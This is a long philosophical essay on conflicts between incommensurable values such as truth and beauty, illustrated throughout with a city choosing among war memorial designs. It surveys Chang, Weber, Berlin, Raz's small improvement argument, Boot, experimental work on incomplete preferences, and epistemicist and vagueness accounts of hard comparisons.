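# Conflicts between incommensurable values: compromise or arbitrary choice

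## What it means for values to conflict and to lack a common measure

A conflict of values arises when two or more things worth having, such as truth, justice and beauty, count in favour of different choices. An honest answer may be unkind, and a fair distribution may be wasteful. If a single unit could measure every value, the way money measures the price of both bread and coal, people could in principle settle such conflicts by arithmetic. Many philosophers deny that such a unit exists. They call values without a common unit incommensurable, and they disagree about what a person can reasonably do when such values conflict.

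Suppose a city has to choose among three final designs for a war memorial. Design A is a full documentary record on plain panels, with dates, orders, letters home and the commanders' blunders. Design B is a work of pure form in stone that carries only names. Design C puts a shortened record on a fairly handsome structure. A jury scores each design from 0 to 10 for truth and for beauty.

| Design | Character | Truth | Beauty |
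|---|---|---|---|
| A | Full documentary record | 9 | 2 |
| B | Pure form | 2 | 9 |
| C | Mixture | 5 | 5 |

Justice concerns which of the war's dead the memorial names. They include the city's soldiers, civilians killed in air raids, foreign forced labourers, and some men whom the army shot for desertion. This question arises for all three designs, so justice has no column of its own. It can still conflict with the other two values, since a longer list of names takes up surface that the sculptor of B would rather leave bare.

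The marks are stipulated, and adding them requires an exchange rate, meaning the amount of one value that exactly makes up for the loss of a given amount of another. The table doesn't give one, so the totals depend on the scales the jury happened to use. With the marks as they stand, A and B get 11 each and C gets 10, which seems to put the mixture last. If the jury had marked beauty out of 100 and truth out of 10, the same opinions would have given beauty marks of 20, 90 and 50. The totals would then have been 29, 92 and 55, and B would have won easily.

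### Values, options and scales

Truth and beauty are values, and the designs are options that bear those values to different degrees. Ranking the values does not by itself rank the options. Ruth Chang (2013), in *Incommensurability (and Incomparability)*, describes an emergency-room doctor who could save lives for twenty hours a day but works sixteen and spends some of the remaining hours on good meals. Human life matters more than good food in almost any choice one can think of, yet the doctor has not misjudged the value of either. Similarly, a council could think truth more important than beauty and still be right to prefer a beautiful memorial with a small omission to an ugly one with none.

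Chang also argues that every comparison must be made in some respect. One stick can be greater than another in length or in mass, but not simply greater, and she thinks "better" works the same way. Design A may be better than B for teaching schoolchildren and worse for a silent ceremony. The city needs to know which is better as a memorial, a standard that includes truth, beauty and justice together. James Griffin and David Wiggins, among others, disagree that the standard must have content of its own and think a bare notion such as "value" will do. If Chang is right, though, some of the jury's disagreement may be about what a memorial is for.

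The marks on an ordinal scale give only an order, such as first, second and third. A cardinal scale also shows how large the differences are, and it can be either an interval scale or a ratio scale. An interval scale such as Celsius allows differences to be compared but has no meaningful zero, so 20 degrees is not twice as hot as 10. A ratio scale such as length does have a meaningful zero, so one length can be twice another.

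If the jury's marks are merely ordinal, adding them is pointless. The beauty marks of 2 for A, 5 for C and 9 for B then mean only that B is more beautiful than C and C more beautiful than A. Marks of 2, 8 and 9 would convey the same order, but they would change the totals to 11 for A, 11 for B and 13 for C, moving C, the mixture, from last place to first.

Even if both columns are cardinal, the city lacks a common measure, a single unit that expresses amounts of both values. Similarly, we can measure a room's length and temperature as exactly as we like, but it makes no sense to ask whether the room is longer than it is warm.

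### Three meanings of "incommensurable"

The idea of incommensurability comes from Greek geometry. The Pythagoreans found that the diagonal of a square with sides of length 1 is the square root of 2, which no ratio of whole numbers can express. As Chang observes, the real numbers put both lengths on one scale, so the first famous case of incommensurability was not a genuine one. Failing to find a common unit among those tried so far is weak evidence that none exists. Aristotle applied the word to goods, holding that some are so different that money does not truly measure them, though he allowed that a currency might measure them well enough for practical purposes.

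Later philosophers have used the word for several claims that are easy to confuse. Chang counts six, three of which matter for the memorial.

In one usage, values are incommensurable when people cannot fully realise all of them together. This is incompatibility, which does not depend on whether the values share a unit. A mason with a fixed quantity of stone can make a wall of given thickness higher only by reducing its length, although both dimensions are measured in metres. Conversely, if a sculptor produced a design that scored 9 for truth and 9 for beauty, those two values would largely cease to conflict in the competition, but the two scores would still have no common unit. In the hard cases, the values conflict and there is no unit for determining how much of one is worth how much of the other.

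In a second usage, which Chang recommends as the proper one, values are incommensurable when they lack a common unit. She distinguishes the weak claim that no single unit measures all values from the strong claim that no two values share a unit. The memorial case depends on an intermediate claim, that truth and beauty lack a common unit.

Much of the argument for the weak claim appeals to our attitudes. If one unit measured the value of both a child and a beach holiday, grief at losing the child should differ from disappointment about the holiday only in amount, and hardly anyone believes that. Kant similarly distinguished things that have a dignity from things that have a price. The argument is persuasive where it applies, but it separates goods with a special status from commodities, and truth and beauty do not clearly belong to either group. Someone could therefore accept the argument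 and still hold that truth and beauty share a common measure.

The third usage concerns options. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incommensurable Values* calls two bearers of value incommensurable when neither is better than the other and they are not equally good. It keeps "incomparable" for the narrower case in which no positive relation of value holds between them. The two terms differ in application if there is a positive relation besides better, worse and equal. Chang has proposed one, which she calls parity, and options on a par would be incommensurable but not incomparable. Both kinds of options are worth distinguishing from incommensurable values, which lack a common measure.

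The lack of a common unit does not imply the lack of a ranking, though the inference is a natural one. Chang, in the *Introduction* to a collection of essays she edited in 1997, calls this a platitude of measurement theory, since one act can be morally better than another without being better by 2.34 units. The memorial is an example. Suppose a design D has the same list of names as A, and scores 9 for truth and 3 for beauty. D is the better memorial because it is just as truthful as A and a little more beautiful, so ranking them requires no exchange rate between truth and beauty.

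Or suppose the council holds that no amount of beauty could outweigh the wrong of leaving out the forced labourers. It can then rank every design that names them above every design that does not, again without any unit. Philosophers call this relation trumping. Griffin listed it among the kinds of incommensurability, which is confusing because trumping makes some options very easy to rank.

So the lack of a common unit leaves open whether A and B can be ranked. D beats A because it gives up nothing, whereas A and B each give up a great deal. Deciding whether A or B is better, or whether they are equally good, takes a separate argument that starts from small improvements to one of them. However, if two options really cannot be ranked, no cardinal scale can measure them both in the respect that matters.

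Philosophers also disagree about how much the lack of a common unit matters. John Finnis, Wiggins and Michael Stocker have each argued that without one, the instruction to produce the greatest amount of value makes no sense. Cass Sunstein has objected on similar grounds to cost–benefit analysis of things like pristine beaches and civil rights. Chang replies that these methods may be workable without a precise unit, but that they do require comparability, because nobody can trade costs against benefits if the two do not compare at all. That seems right, so the damage to ordinary decision-making depends mostly on whether values are incommensurable in the third usage.

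### One value or many

Value monism is the view that all values reduce to a single one. One value reduces to another if having the first is nothing more than having the second. For instance, a painting's beauty would reduce to pleasure if being beautiful were nothing more than giving pleasure to those who look at it. Jeremy Bentham thought the single value was pleasure, and John Stuart Mill thought it was happiness. Value pluralism is the view that there are several values and that none of them reduces to another.

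On a monist view, the city's problem looks shallower than it first appeared. The jury would be comparing how much happiness A and B would bring, and truth and beauty would conflict only as two ways of producing happiness. The comparison might be hard to work out, but it would have an answer. Stocker has questioned whether this follows from monism. The sharp pleasure of hearing good news and the slow pleasure of an afternoon on a beach are both pleasures, yet a person may have to give up one kind for the other and reasonably regret it.

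Pluralism does not settle whether values share a common measure. Two distinct kinds of good could still trade off at a fixed rate, so showing that truth and beauty are distinct values is not enough to show that they lack a common measure. According to Chang, most philosophers find monism implausible, but she adds that the debate depends on how to tell one value from another, a question on which philosophers have made little progress.

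### Weber and Berlin on the conflict

In *Science as a Vocation*, a 1917 lecture to students in Munich, the German sociologist Max Weber said that the world's "value spheres" stand in irreconcilable conflict. He borrowed John Stuart Mill's remark that anyone who starts from pure experience arrives at polytheism. Weber said that something can be sacred because it is not beautiful, and that something can be beautiful in the very respect in which it is not good, citing Baudelaire's *Fleurs du mal* for the latter. He considered it a commonplace that a thing may be true without being beautiful, holy or good.

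Max Weber's main example is the Sermon on the Mount. Its ethic requires a person to turn the other cheek, while another requires him to resist evil because he would otherwise share responsibility for its victory. The individual must decide "which is God for him and which is the devil", and no professor can decide it for him.

Weber thought that scholarship could inform the choice between ultimate values. Scholars can tell people which means an end requires, what side effects they will have to accept, and which ultimate position a practical stand consistently follows from. A historian could tell the council which names the archives support, and a philosopher could point out that a councillor's reason for naming the civilians also applies to the labourers. The council would still have to choose, and Weber did not think that compromise removed that need. He granted that people compromise at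 every turn, but he denied that there can be true compromise between ultimate values, and he thought much of everyday life shallow because people avoid noticing that they are mixing conflicting values.

Weber's examples support less than he concludes. That a panel can be true and ugly shows that truth and beauty are two values. That it can be true in the same respect that makes it ugly, as a list of injuries might be, shows that more of one sometimes means less of the other. These facts don't show that there is no better choice between the two. For that, Weber relies on a claim about proof. Medicine presupposes that life is worth preserving and aesthetics presupposes that there are works of art, and neither discipline can demonstrate the worth of what it presupposes. But A may be better than B even if nobody can demonstrate it. Someone who thinks that moral reasons can be good without amounting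 to scientific proof may accept that there is no demonstration and still hold that A is better.

Isaiah Berlin agreed with Weber that values collide. In *The Pursuit of the Ideal* (1988), he called a perfect whole in which all good things coexist "conceptually incoherent" and concluded that we are "doomed to choose", often with irreparable loss. In *Two Concepts of Liberty*, Berlin (1969) had already applied this view to politics, arguing that where people agree on ends, only questions of means remain, and those are technical.

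Berlin (2014) gave his fullest list of conflicts between values in a short credo written for a 1994 degree ceremony in Toronto and published after his death. He wrote that complete liberty would leave the wolves free to eat the sheep, so it cannot coexist with complete equality. He also wrote that justice is not fully compatible with mercy, and that knowing one has an incurable disease makes one neither happier nor freer.

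Weber called for a decision between conflicting values, but Berlin favored compromise: "So much liberty for so much equality", so much justice for so much compassion. His reason was partly historical. He blamed the mass killings of the twentieth century on people's belief that the great questions have one true answer and that they have found it, because people who believe this will accept any sacrifice to put the answer into effect. This is a serious argument against refusing all compromise in governing a country. It is a much weaker argument for any particular compromise, or for the claim that a city would be wrong to build A or B undiluted.

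Weber and Berlin may disagree partly because they had different cases in mind. Weber's clearest examples are ultimate attitudes to life, and it is hard to see what it would mean to obey half of the Sermon on the Mount. Berlin's are goods that come in degrees, and he claims that *complete* liberty excludes *complete* equality, which leaves room for a good deal of both. A memorial can involve both kinds of choice, since its text can be longer or shorter, but the name of a man shot for desertion must be either included or left out.

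Berlin's formula, "so much for so much", sounds like an exchange rate, but if liberty and equality have no common measure, it is unclear what sets the rate. The parties might set it by bargaining, but then the rate would reflect what they agreed to rather than what the values are worth. Berlin offered no method and admitted that he had no dramatic answer.

The city has several options. It could look for a common measure, for instance by asking residents what they would pay for each design, and build the one with the highest total. It could adopt a proportional mixture, which gives truth and beauty each a fixed share or weight. It could take the middle course between the extremes because it is the middle, whatever share each value gets. It could reach a compromise that depends on neither weights nor a midpoint, say by putting B in the square and a smaller version of the record in the town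 hall, so that each side gets something but less than it could have had. Or it could conclude that more than one design is rationally permissible and choose one of those, although no reason shows it to be better than the rest or equally good.

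## The argument that some options cannot be ranked

Joseph Raz, a legal philosopher, imagined a person who could succeed as either a lawyer or a clarinettist. Neither career seems better for her than the other, but they are not equally good either. If they were, any improvement to one would make that one better than the other. But if the law firm offered her slightly longer holidays, the legal career would be a little better than before and still wouldn't seem better than the musical one.

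Chang later named this the small improvement argument. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives its general form, in which A+ is a slightly improved version of A and every comparison uses the same standard:

1. A is neither better nor worse than B.
2. A+ is better than A.
3. A+ is not better than B.
4. Therefore A is neither better than B, nor worse, nor equally good.

If A and B were equally good, anything better than A would also be better than B. A+ is better than A but not better than B, so A and B are not equally good. By the first premise, neither is better than the other, so none of the three relations holds between them.

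The memorial competition is an example, with design D in the place of A+. If A is neither better nor worse than B, D is better than A, and D is not better than B, then A and B are not equally good. The second premise is very secure, since D matches A on truth and is slightly more beautiful. The other two rest on judgments about these particular designs. A juror who is sure that A is better than B will reject the first, and a juror who thinks A and B are exactly equal will reject the third.

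Someone convinced that any two options have a ranking can also use that principle to reject the argument. D is better than A, so if every pair has a ranking, either the first or the third judgment must be mistaken. The small improvement argument won't persuade a person who holds that principle more firmly than any judgment about a case. But she has to accept that every hard choice between such designs has an exact point at which slightly more beauty changes the ranking.

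The argument is older than Raz's example about careers and began in the theory of preference. The statistician Leonard Savage hinted at it in 1954. In 1958 the mathematical psychologist R. Duncan Luce published a version that he credited to the decision theorist Howard Raiffa, and the philosopher Ronald de Sousa discussed it in 1974. Derek Parfit, Walter Sinnott-Armstrong and Raz took it up in the mid-1980s. In the version about preference, a person has no preference between A and B, prefers A+ to A, and still doesn't prefer A+ to B. She is therefore not indifferent between A and B. Economists call such preferences incomplete. Options that a person's preferences don't rank may still be ranked in value, since a patient may have no preference between two treatments even though one is better for her.

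### Boot's chain of policies

Raz's example relies on a small change, so the two careers could still be roughly equal. In *Compromise Between Incommensurable Ethical Values*, the philosopher Martijn Boot (2020) tries to rule out rough equality too. He compares one egalitarian policy with a chain of welfare policies. All the welfare policies distribute income less fairly than the egalitarian one, and each produces more welfare than the policy below it in the chain.

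Boot assumes that welfare policies producing hardly any extra welfare are worse than the egalitarian policy, because they are less fair, and that those producing vastly more are better. Some policies in between are neither definitely better nor definitely worse than the egalitarian policy, and Boot picks two of these. Welfare policy 2 produces significantly more welfare than welfare policy 1 and is therefore significantly better. Yet policy 2 is still not better than the egalitarian policy, which is much fairer.

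If policy 1 were exactly as good as the egalitarian policy, policy 2 would be better than the egalitarian policy, which it isn't. Likewise, if any policy in the zone were exactly as good as the egalitarian policy, every policy above it would be better than the egalitarian policy and every policy below it would be worse, so the zone would shrink to a single level. If the zone contains two or more policies, therefore, none of them is exactly as good as the egalitarian policy. Moving up the chain, the welfare policies go from worse than the egalitarian policy to better without ever equalling it, which Boot calls the paradox of absent equivalence.

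Boot's claim that policy 1 and the egalitarian policy are not even roughly equal depends on a wide zone. If they were roughly equal, he argues, a considerable improvement to policy 1 should make it considerably better than the egalitarian policy. Since it doesn't, the two are not even roughly equal anywhere in the zone. Boot therefore argues that reason cannot fix the terms of a compromise between such values.

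Boot had already given a numerical example of this kind in *Problems of Incommensurability* (2017). A disease has a serious and a milder form, each affecting 500 patients, and a city's health service can afford only 500 treatments. Treatment adds one quality-adjusted life year, a unit that combines length and quality of life, for a seriously ill patient and two for a patient with the milder form. The city can therefore gain 500 such years by treating the seriously ill or 1,000 by treating the others. Boot judges that neither policy is better. He then raises the 1,000 to 2,000 and finds it plausible that treating the less ill is still not better.

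People could reasonably disagree with Boot about that last step. Someone who thinks that four times the health benefit is decisive will place the top of the zone lower than he does. If she still accepts that the zone has some width, she has to agree that no policy in it equals the other. But the case against rough equality weakens as the zone narrows.

Boot supports his wide zone with a survey by the health economist Erik Nord, who asked people, including medical professionals, how much total benefit they would sacrifice to give priority to the worst-off. The weights implied by their answers differed by as much as a factor of 70. Boot finds it hard to believe that one of these weights is right and every well-informed person who gave another is wrong. But the survey is weaker evidence than it looks, because each respondent may have had an exact rate of exchange in mind, and so no zone, and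 because people often disagree widely about questions that have correct answers. Boot himself says his arguments make the conclusion plausible but do not demonstrate it.

### Friendship, money and loss

Raz also argued that some goods are incommensurable because of what they are. Most people would be indignant if someone offered them a large sum of money to leave their spouse for a month. Raz thought this was partly because of what such an exchange symbolises. Being someone's companion includes believing that companionship and money are incommensurable, so a person willing to name a price lacks something the relationship requires. The same applies to friendship.

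Raz held that people who give up companionship for money are not acting against reason, as they would be if companionship were worth more than money. In his view they have chosen a kind of life that may be fulfilling in many ways but has no room for companionship.

Chang objects that Raz's account makes incommensurability depend on convention. If a social practice such as marriage determines what the people in it must believe about money, then companionship and money would be incommensurable for those people and perhaps not for anyone else. A defender of Raz could accept this and say that incommensurability is real even if it holds only for people in certain practices. Conventions do create some goods. Winning at chess, for example, is possible only because people agreed on the rules.

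A further difficulty is that a belief can be necessary for a relationship without being true. An athlete may have to believe she will win to compete well, and still lose. Similarly, friends may have to believe that friendship has no price, but their need to believe it doesn't show that it's true.

Even if Raz is right about friendship, his argument works better for truth and money than for truth and beauty. A council that took a family's money to leave a deserter's name off the memorial would show that it didn't take the record seriously. But an editor who cuts a few accurate sentences because they spoil a page can still care about truth. Being truthful seems compatible with comparing truth with beauty.

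The philosopher Elizabeth Anderson similarly argues that a ranking of two goods is neither true nor false if making it would serve no practical purpose. She thinks it would be foolish and boring to rank every work of art by its worth. In her view, someone who could save her dying mother only by giving up a friendship should ask what she owes her mother and her friend, rather than which is worth more. Chang replies that people do sometimes have to compare such goods. A city with three sculpture designs for one square has to compare them, even if ranking all the sculpture in the world would be pointless.

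James Griffin thought it a mistake to infer from a painful loss that the options had no ranking. A loss is irreplaceable when the chosen option offers nothing of the same kind, and this can happen even when the choice is easy. Someone who much prefers vanilla may choose two scoops of it over one of chocolate and still miss the chocolate, but she would miss nothing if she chose two scoops of vanilla over one.

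The same caution applies to tragic choices. In *Sophie's Choice*, a guard at a Nazi camp makes a mother choose which of her two children will live, and both will die if she refuses. Her loss is irreplaceable, but her duties to the two children may be exactly equal, so the case doesn't show that some options cannot be ranked. Jean-Paul Sartre's pupil, who had to choose between joining the Free French and staying with his mother, is a better candidate because different values favour each side, not because giving up either would be painful. Similarly, if the city builds B, its historians will regret the lost record, but they might regret it just as much if B were plainly the better memorial.

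### How far the failure of ranking reaches

Berlin claimed only that some human goals are not comparable. John Finnis and Germain Grisez, who lead the school called new natural law theory, go further and hold that there are seven or eight basic goods, including life, play, knowledge, aesthetic experience and friendship, and that none of them is, as such, better than any other. Robert George, who shares their view, applies it to the particular instances of these goods that people choose between. Finnis even applies it to choices within a single good, because a beach holiday and a mountain holiday each have an appeal that the other lacks.

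If this is right, A and B cannot be ranked in intrinsic worth, because A offers more knowledge and B more aesthetic experience. The same is true of any other pair of designs in which one is better on knowledge and the other on aesthetic experience, even if one design's lead is much larger than the other's. The theorists accept that people can still choose rationally on other grounds. A person may feel more drawn to one option or have a prior commitment to it, or one option may break a moral norm. One good may also depend causally on another, as all future enjoyment of music depends on staying alive.

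Koons, in *Incommensurability, Incomparability and Prudence*, accepts Berlin's claim but rejects the stronger one. He thinks natural law theorists adopted the stronger claim partly to refute consequentialism, the view that the right act is the one with the best overall consequences. Koons agrees that consequentialism requires all goods to be comparable, but points out that one can reject it without denying that all goods are comparable. Someone might reject consequentialism because some acts are wrong whatever their results, or because a benefit to one person doesn't cancel a harm to another.

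Grisez, Joseph Boyle and Olaf Tollefsen also argued from free will. They held that a person can choose freely between two options only if it would make sense for her to take either one. If she saw that one was better, taking the other would make no sense, so free choice requires incommensurable options. Koons replies that this would establish incommensurability only where people choose freely, which perhaps they don't always do. He adds that a person might be free because she doesn't know which option is better, or because she could have attended to different features of each. The last suggestion seems especially natural for the memorial, since a juror who votes for B after thinking mostly about the evening light on the stone could have thought about the letters home instead.

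He also doubts the theorists' claim that feelings and commitments can settle a choice between options that cannot be ranked. If a juror's liking for B counts as a good, it is one more good she cannot weigh against the others. A commitment she may revoke whenever she likes can hardly bind her.

Chang's argument from extreme cases is a more direct objection to the strong thesis. A great instance of one value often plainly outranks a trivial instance of another. For example, a memorial that accurately records everyone in the city who died is clearly better than a blank slab whose only merit is a slightly more pleasing grain, even though the slab is more beautiful. One such pair refutes the claim that two options can never be ranked when one is better in truth and the other in beauty.

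Other philosophers have used cases with the same structure. Parfit compared saving oneself from a minute of discomfort with saving a million people from death or agony, to show that self-interested and impartial reasons are sometimes comparable. Koons compares preserving a young person's life with a trivial instance of play. Natural law theorists can reply that letting a child die for the sake of a game breaks a moral norm, and they already accept that as a ground for preferring one option.

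A fairer test would involve no duty to anyone. Suppose a woman with a free evening can hear the finest concert of her life or find out how many tiles are on her kitchen floor. Both options offer a basic good, and neither is wrong. If the concert is preferable only because she feels drawn to it, someone who felt drawn to the tiles would miss nothing of greater worth by staying at home. That is hard to believe, so the strong thesis is probably false.

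Extreme cases are a much weaker objection to Boot's view. He expects options to lack a ranking only when the values have no common measure, neither value is definitely more important, and the differences on both sides are significant. He agrees that options are comparable when one of the differences is trivial. The record and the slab are like the ends of his chain, while A and B look more like the middle, since choosing either one over the other gains seven points on one value and loses seven on the other.

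### Experiments on incomplete preferences

The small improvement argument relies on judgments that philosophers make about their own examples. Messerli and Reuter (2016), in *Hard cases of comparison*, tested whether other people make the same judgments. They recruited participants online through Amazon's Mechanical Turk and asked 99 to compare successful careers as a lawyer and as an artist. Of the 42 who called neither career better nor worse, 33 gave the same answer after the lawyer's career gained two extra days of holiday. Another 97 people compared two law firms. Of the 92 who at first called neither firm better nor worse, only nine still did when one firm offered the extra days.

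Participants then compared the improved legal career with the original one. Of the 33 people, 20 preferred the improved version after twice answering "neither better nor worse", and so accepted all three premises. The researchers ran the same test on a choice between playing sport and going out with friends, with a dollar as the improvement.

In *How Not to Characterise a Hard Choice*, Reuter and Messerli (2017) then varied how much the choice mattered. They asked 151 people to name two drinks, two events or two courses of study that they couldn't rank, and took 5 per cent off the price of one. Another 161 people named two countries to live in for either one year or 25 years, with an extra dollar a week in one of them.

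| Choice | Still "neither" after the improvement | Of these, accepted all three premises |
|---|---|---|
| Lawyer or artist | 33 | 61% |
| Sport or friends | about 24 | 71% |
| Two drinks | 21 | 29% |
| Two events | 14 | 21% |
| Two courses of study | 29 | 59% |
| Two countries for one year | 39 | 33% |
| Two countries for 25 years | 42 | 52% |

The researchers conclude that people accept all three premises mostly when a choice is important, although the groups are small and the difference between one year and 25 was only marginally significant. They call the full pattern a violation of transitivity, which makes it sound more irrational than it is, because nobody who answers this way prefers A to B, B to C and C to A. Instead, "neither better nor worse" fails to carry over from one pair to the next, as it does whenever two options are incommensurable.

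Most people who rejected the second premise in the smaller choices probably did so because they had just dismissed the improvement as too small to matter. When the researchers put that question alone to 103 other people, between 85 and 91 per cent said that a drink, event or course was better with the discount than without it. A more serious problem is that the 2017 instructions asked people for options where they "could not tell" which was better, and some may have meant that they didn't know.

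Messerli and Reuter also tried to find out how large an improvement must be to tip the choice. Of 155 people choosing between law and architecture, 71 said that neither was better or worse, and on average they wanted about nine extra days of holiday to prefer one. This suggests that small improvements don't settle the choice but large enough ones do, though the question assumed that some number of days would be enough.

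None of these choices had real consequences. Economists have tried to study incomplete preferences with real stakes, which is difficult because a person who has to choose will choose something. According to *Reasons and Means to Model Preferences as Incomplete* (2018), Danan and Ziegelmeyer proposed treating people as unable to rank two options if they will pay a small price to postpone the decision. In *Choice, Deferral and Consistency* (2014), Costa-Gomes, Cueva and colleagues offered people real goods. They forced one group to choose and let another defer at a small cost. The second group's choices were generally more consistent, as one would expect if people who are forced to choose sometimes have no preference to act on.

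In *Revealed Incomplete Preferences* (Nielsen and Rigotti, 2022), subjects ranked gambles for money and were paid according to the preferences the researchers estimated from their rankings. About 40 per cent expressed incomplete preferences, though infrequently, and forcing them to choose produced more inconsistency. In *Revealed preferences under uncertainty* (2019), about half of the subjects behaved as a model of incomplete preferences predicts. *Difficult Decisions* (Halevy, Walker-Jones and Zrill, 2025) found that when people departed from standard expected utility theory, even flexible models of complete preferences often could not explain their choices.

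In *On the Elicitation of Weak Preferences*, Gerasimou (2021) let 138 laboratory subjects choose one or more items from each of 50 menus of consumer goods. Most came close to the textbook model of a person who has complete preferences and is indifferent between a few items. Some apparent failures to rank options may therefore be indifference, which is why the small-improvement test matters.

These experiments make it likely that many people have some incomplete preferences. They are weaker evidence about conflicts of value, because most of the gambles pay out in money and nobody has to trade one kind of good for another. Nielsen and Rigotti attribute the gaps they found more to imprecise tastes than to imprecise beliefs about the odds, so preferences can apparently be incomplete even when only one good is involved. Even if every juror lacked a preference between A and B, one design could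 still be better than the other.

### Designs A and B

If the jury accepts all three premises for A, B and D, it can't defend a vote for B by calling A and B equally good, and A's architect can't win merely by improving the lettering. The jury can still rank D above A, so it should drop A if D is available at the same cost. The choice is then between D and B, and a much larger improvement to D might settle it.

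The premises could be wrong. The jurors may not know enough about the designs, or "better" may be too vague to settle the case. Even if the premises are true, A and B may be comparable, because they could be on a par.

The argument also doesn't cover C, the mixture, which the jury has to compare with A and B separately. Even if A and B can't be ranked against each other, C could be better or worse than both.

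## Other explanations of hard comparisons: ignorance, vagueness, rough equality and parity

The small improvement argument starts from the jurors' impressions that neither A nor B is better and that D's extra point of beauty doesn't settle the matter. Ignorance, vagueness, rough equality and parity could each explain those impressions. Which explanation is right matters to the council because the four differ on whether there is a correct settlement to find.

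### One option is better, but nobody knows which

In *Epistemicism and Commensurability*, Forrester (2022) argues that of any two good things, either one is better or they are equally good. Hard cases seem to be exceptions only because we don't know how the two things compare. On this view, which he calls epistemicism, the jury's question has an answer, just as there is an answer to whether the town hall has an even number of bricks.

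Forrester also argues that his view leaves less unexplained than the view that some designs are incommensurable. Imagine a long series of designs, all as truthful as A, with beauty rising in tiny steps from 0 to 10. Suppose the first is worse than B and the last is better. Forrester needs only one turning point, where the designs go from worse than B to better. Someone who believes in a zone of incommensurable designs needs two, at the bottom and top of the zone, and has to explain why they fall where they do.

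He also thinks that ignorance explains why the zone seems to have blurred edges. It is often unclear whether a comparison is hard or only close to hard. We should expect this if hard comparisons are the ones we know too little about, since people are often unsure how far their knowledge extends.

Having one unexplained boundary instead of two is an advantage, but the remaining one is rather mysterious. It could lie at a beauty mark of 4.137, say, and nothing about the archives, the stone or the jurors' attitudes seems to put it there rather than at 4.138. Andersson and Herlitz make a related objection in *Value Incommensurability*, a 2022 collection of essays, where they say that further study or expert advice wouldn't help anyone determine whether music is a higher art than sculpture, or whether hearing matters more than speech. By contrast, if we don't know which of two bridges is longer,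 we at least know what would settle the question.

Epistemicists can reply that there are truths no method can discover. They can also point out that much of our ignorance is ordinary. The jurors don't know how many visitors will read A's panels in fifty years, and that may explain some of their hesitation. But they might still hesitate if they knew about every future visit, so ordinary ignorance probably doesn't explain all of it.

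The philosopher Donald Regan reached a similar conclusion from what practical reason requires. He defended full comparability for "good" in the sense of G. E. Moore, who thought of goodness as a single simple property. Roughly, Regan argued that anyone who chooses for a reason needs grounds for taking one option rather than the other, and that only a comparison could supply them. This may explain why we would like all options to be comparable, but it is weaker evidence that they are, because some choices may lack such grounds.

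If epistemicism is true, a juror who thinks A is better and a juror who thinks B is better can't both be right. A compromise might still be sensible as insurance against a bad mistake. But if C were the right design, it would be right because it was the best memorial, not because it gave each juror something.

### An argument from grammar

Dorr, Nebel and Zuehl (2022), in *The case for comparability*, make a more surprising case for full comparability, based on how people use comparatives such as "taller", "funnier" and "better". They argue that every genuine comparative ranks any two things to which it applies. If two student papers each have some degree of quality, for example, then either one is better or they are equally good. The claim doesn't extend to comparing the heights of the Eiffel Tower and the square root of two, because a number has no height.

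Part of their evidence is that people readily make certain inferences. If Taylor's paper isn't as good as Kyle's, then Kyle's is better than Taylor's. If Alex had no more fun than Sam, then Sam had at least as much fun as Alex. Both inferences would fail for incommensurable items. One could reply that people use such sentences only when they already assume that the two items are comparable. But a teacher who says that even if Taylor's paper is better than Kyle's, Taylor will only get an A minus for the course doesn't seem to be assuming anything about how the papers compare.

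Their other main argument starts from the idea that a good memorial is better than one that isn't good. Suppose D is only just good, A just misses being good, and B can't be ranked against either. If B is good, it is better than A, and if it isn't, D is better than B. Either way, B can be ranked against one of them, which contradicts the assumption. To avoid this, someone who believes in incommensurable options could say that when two options are hard to compare, either both are good or neither is. She would have to say the same about "very good" and "one of the best", and it would be odd if trading truth against beauty suddenly became easy whenever only one of the options met one of these standards.

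She might instead deny that a good memorial is always better than one that isn't good. That principle could be a rule of thumb that fails near the line between good and not good. The philosopher Johan Gustafsson rejects it for "good" because it conflicts with incomparability. Dorr and colleagues answer that someone who dismisses this inference as a mistake has to explain why she trusts others that rest on the same kind of evidence. For example, we all infer that if A is better than B and B is better than C, then A is better than C. This reply is strong because the small improvement argument itself relies on inferences of that kind.

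Still, the argument establishes at most that A is better than B, worse than B or equally good. It gives the jury no way of finding out which. Dorr and colleagues think that comparatives like "better" are vague, and they don't attribute hard cases to ignorance.

### "Better" as a vague word

A vague word has borderline cases. Some men, for example, are neither clearly bald nor clearly not bald, even if we know exactly how many hairs they have. The philosopher John Broome thinks that "better than" is vague in this way and that people mistake its borderline cases for incommensurable options. If A and B are incommensurable, neither is better and they are not equally good. In a borderline case, either A is better, B is better or they are equally good, but it is indeterminate which.

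Broome argued that vagueness and incommensurability can't exist together. His argument relies on his collapsing principle: if it is false that B is better than A, and not false that A is better than B, then A is better than B. The idea is that any such asymmetry is enough to make A better, just as the slightest tilt of a balance is enough to show that one object is heavier than another.

Suppose the series of increasingly beautiful designs contains a zone of designs that are incommensurable with B. Because "better" is vague, the top of this zone should be blurred, so for some design E it should be neither true nor false that E is better than B. But it is false that B is better than E, since B isn't better even than the less beautiful designs inside the zone. By the collapsing principle, E is therefore better than B, so it isn't a borderline case. The zone must then have a sharp edge, which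 is hard to believe if "better" is vague. Broome concludes that there is no such zone.

Dorr and colleagues agree with Broome that hard cases are vague, but they give a counterexample to his collapsing principle. Workers are enlarging a bronze statue by soldering a bronze crown to its head, and they have reached a point where it is indeterminate whether the crown is part of the statue. The original bronze isn't heavier than the statue, and it is indeterminate whether the statue is heavier than the original bronze, so the principle implies that the statue is heavier. Similarly, the statue isn't heavier than the original bronze and the crown together, and it is indeterminate whether those together are heavier than the statue, so the principle implies that they are. The statue would then weigh more than the original bronze but less than the bronze and crown together, as if only part of the crown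 belonged to it.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites other counterexamples by Erik Carlson, Luke Elson and Gustafsson. Some philosophers have tried to repair the principle, but because of its problems, Broome has not proved that incommensurability is impossible.

The vagueness view has other support, however. We already know that evaluative words are vague, so if vagueness can explain the hard cases, we don't need incommensurability or a new relation of value. Vagueness also explains why people will say of a man with thinning hair that he isn't bald, but he isn't not bald either. They aren't contradicting themselves, because they mean that he is neither definitely bald nor definitely not bald. Dorr and colleagues think the same is true of someone who says that neither of two comedians is funnier and that they aren't equally funny. If the jurors mean only that neither A nor D is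 definitely better than B, and that B isn't definitely better than A, the small improvement argument doesn't rule out a ranking.

Chang disagrees because she thinks a hard comparison leaves a question open in a way that a borderline case doesn't. Once we decide whether to call a borderline man bald, nothing of substance remains to discuss. If the jurors decided to call A better, they would still wonder which design they should build. Dorr and colleagues reply that "good career" is plainly vague, since a single cent of salary never seems to make the difference between a good career and one that isn't. Yet people who disagree about whether a borderline career is good also seem to disagree about something real. This seems right, and suggests that vagueness about important matters feels different from vagueness about baldness.

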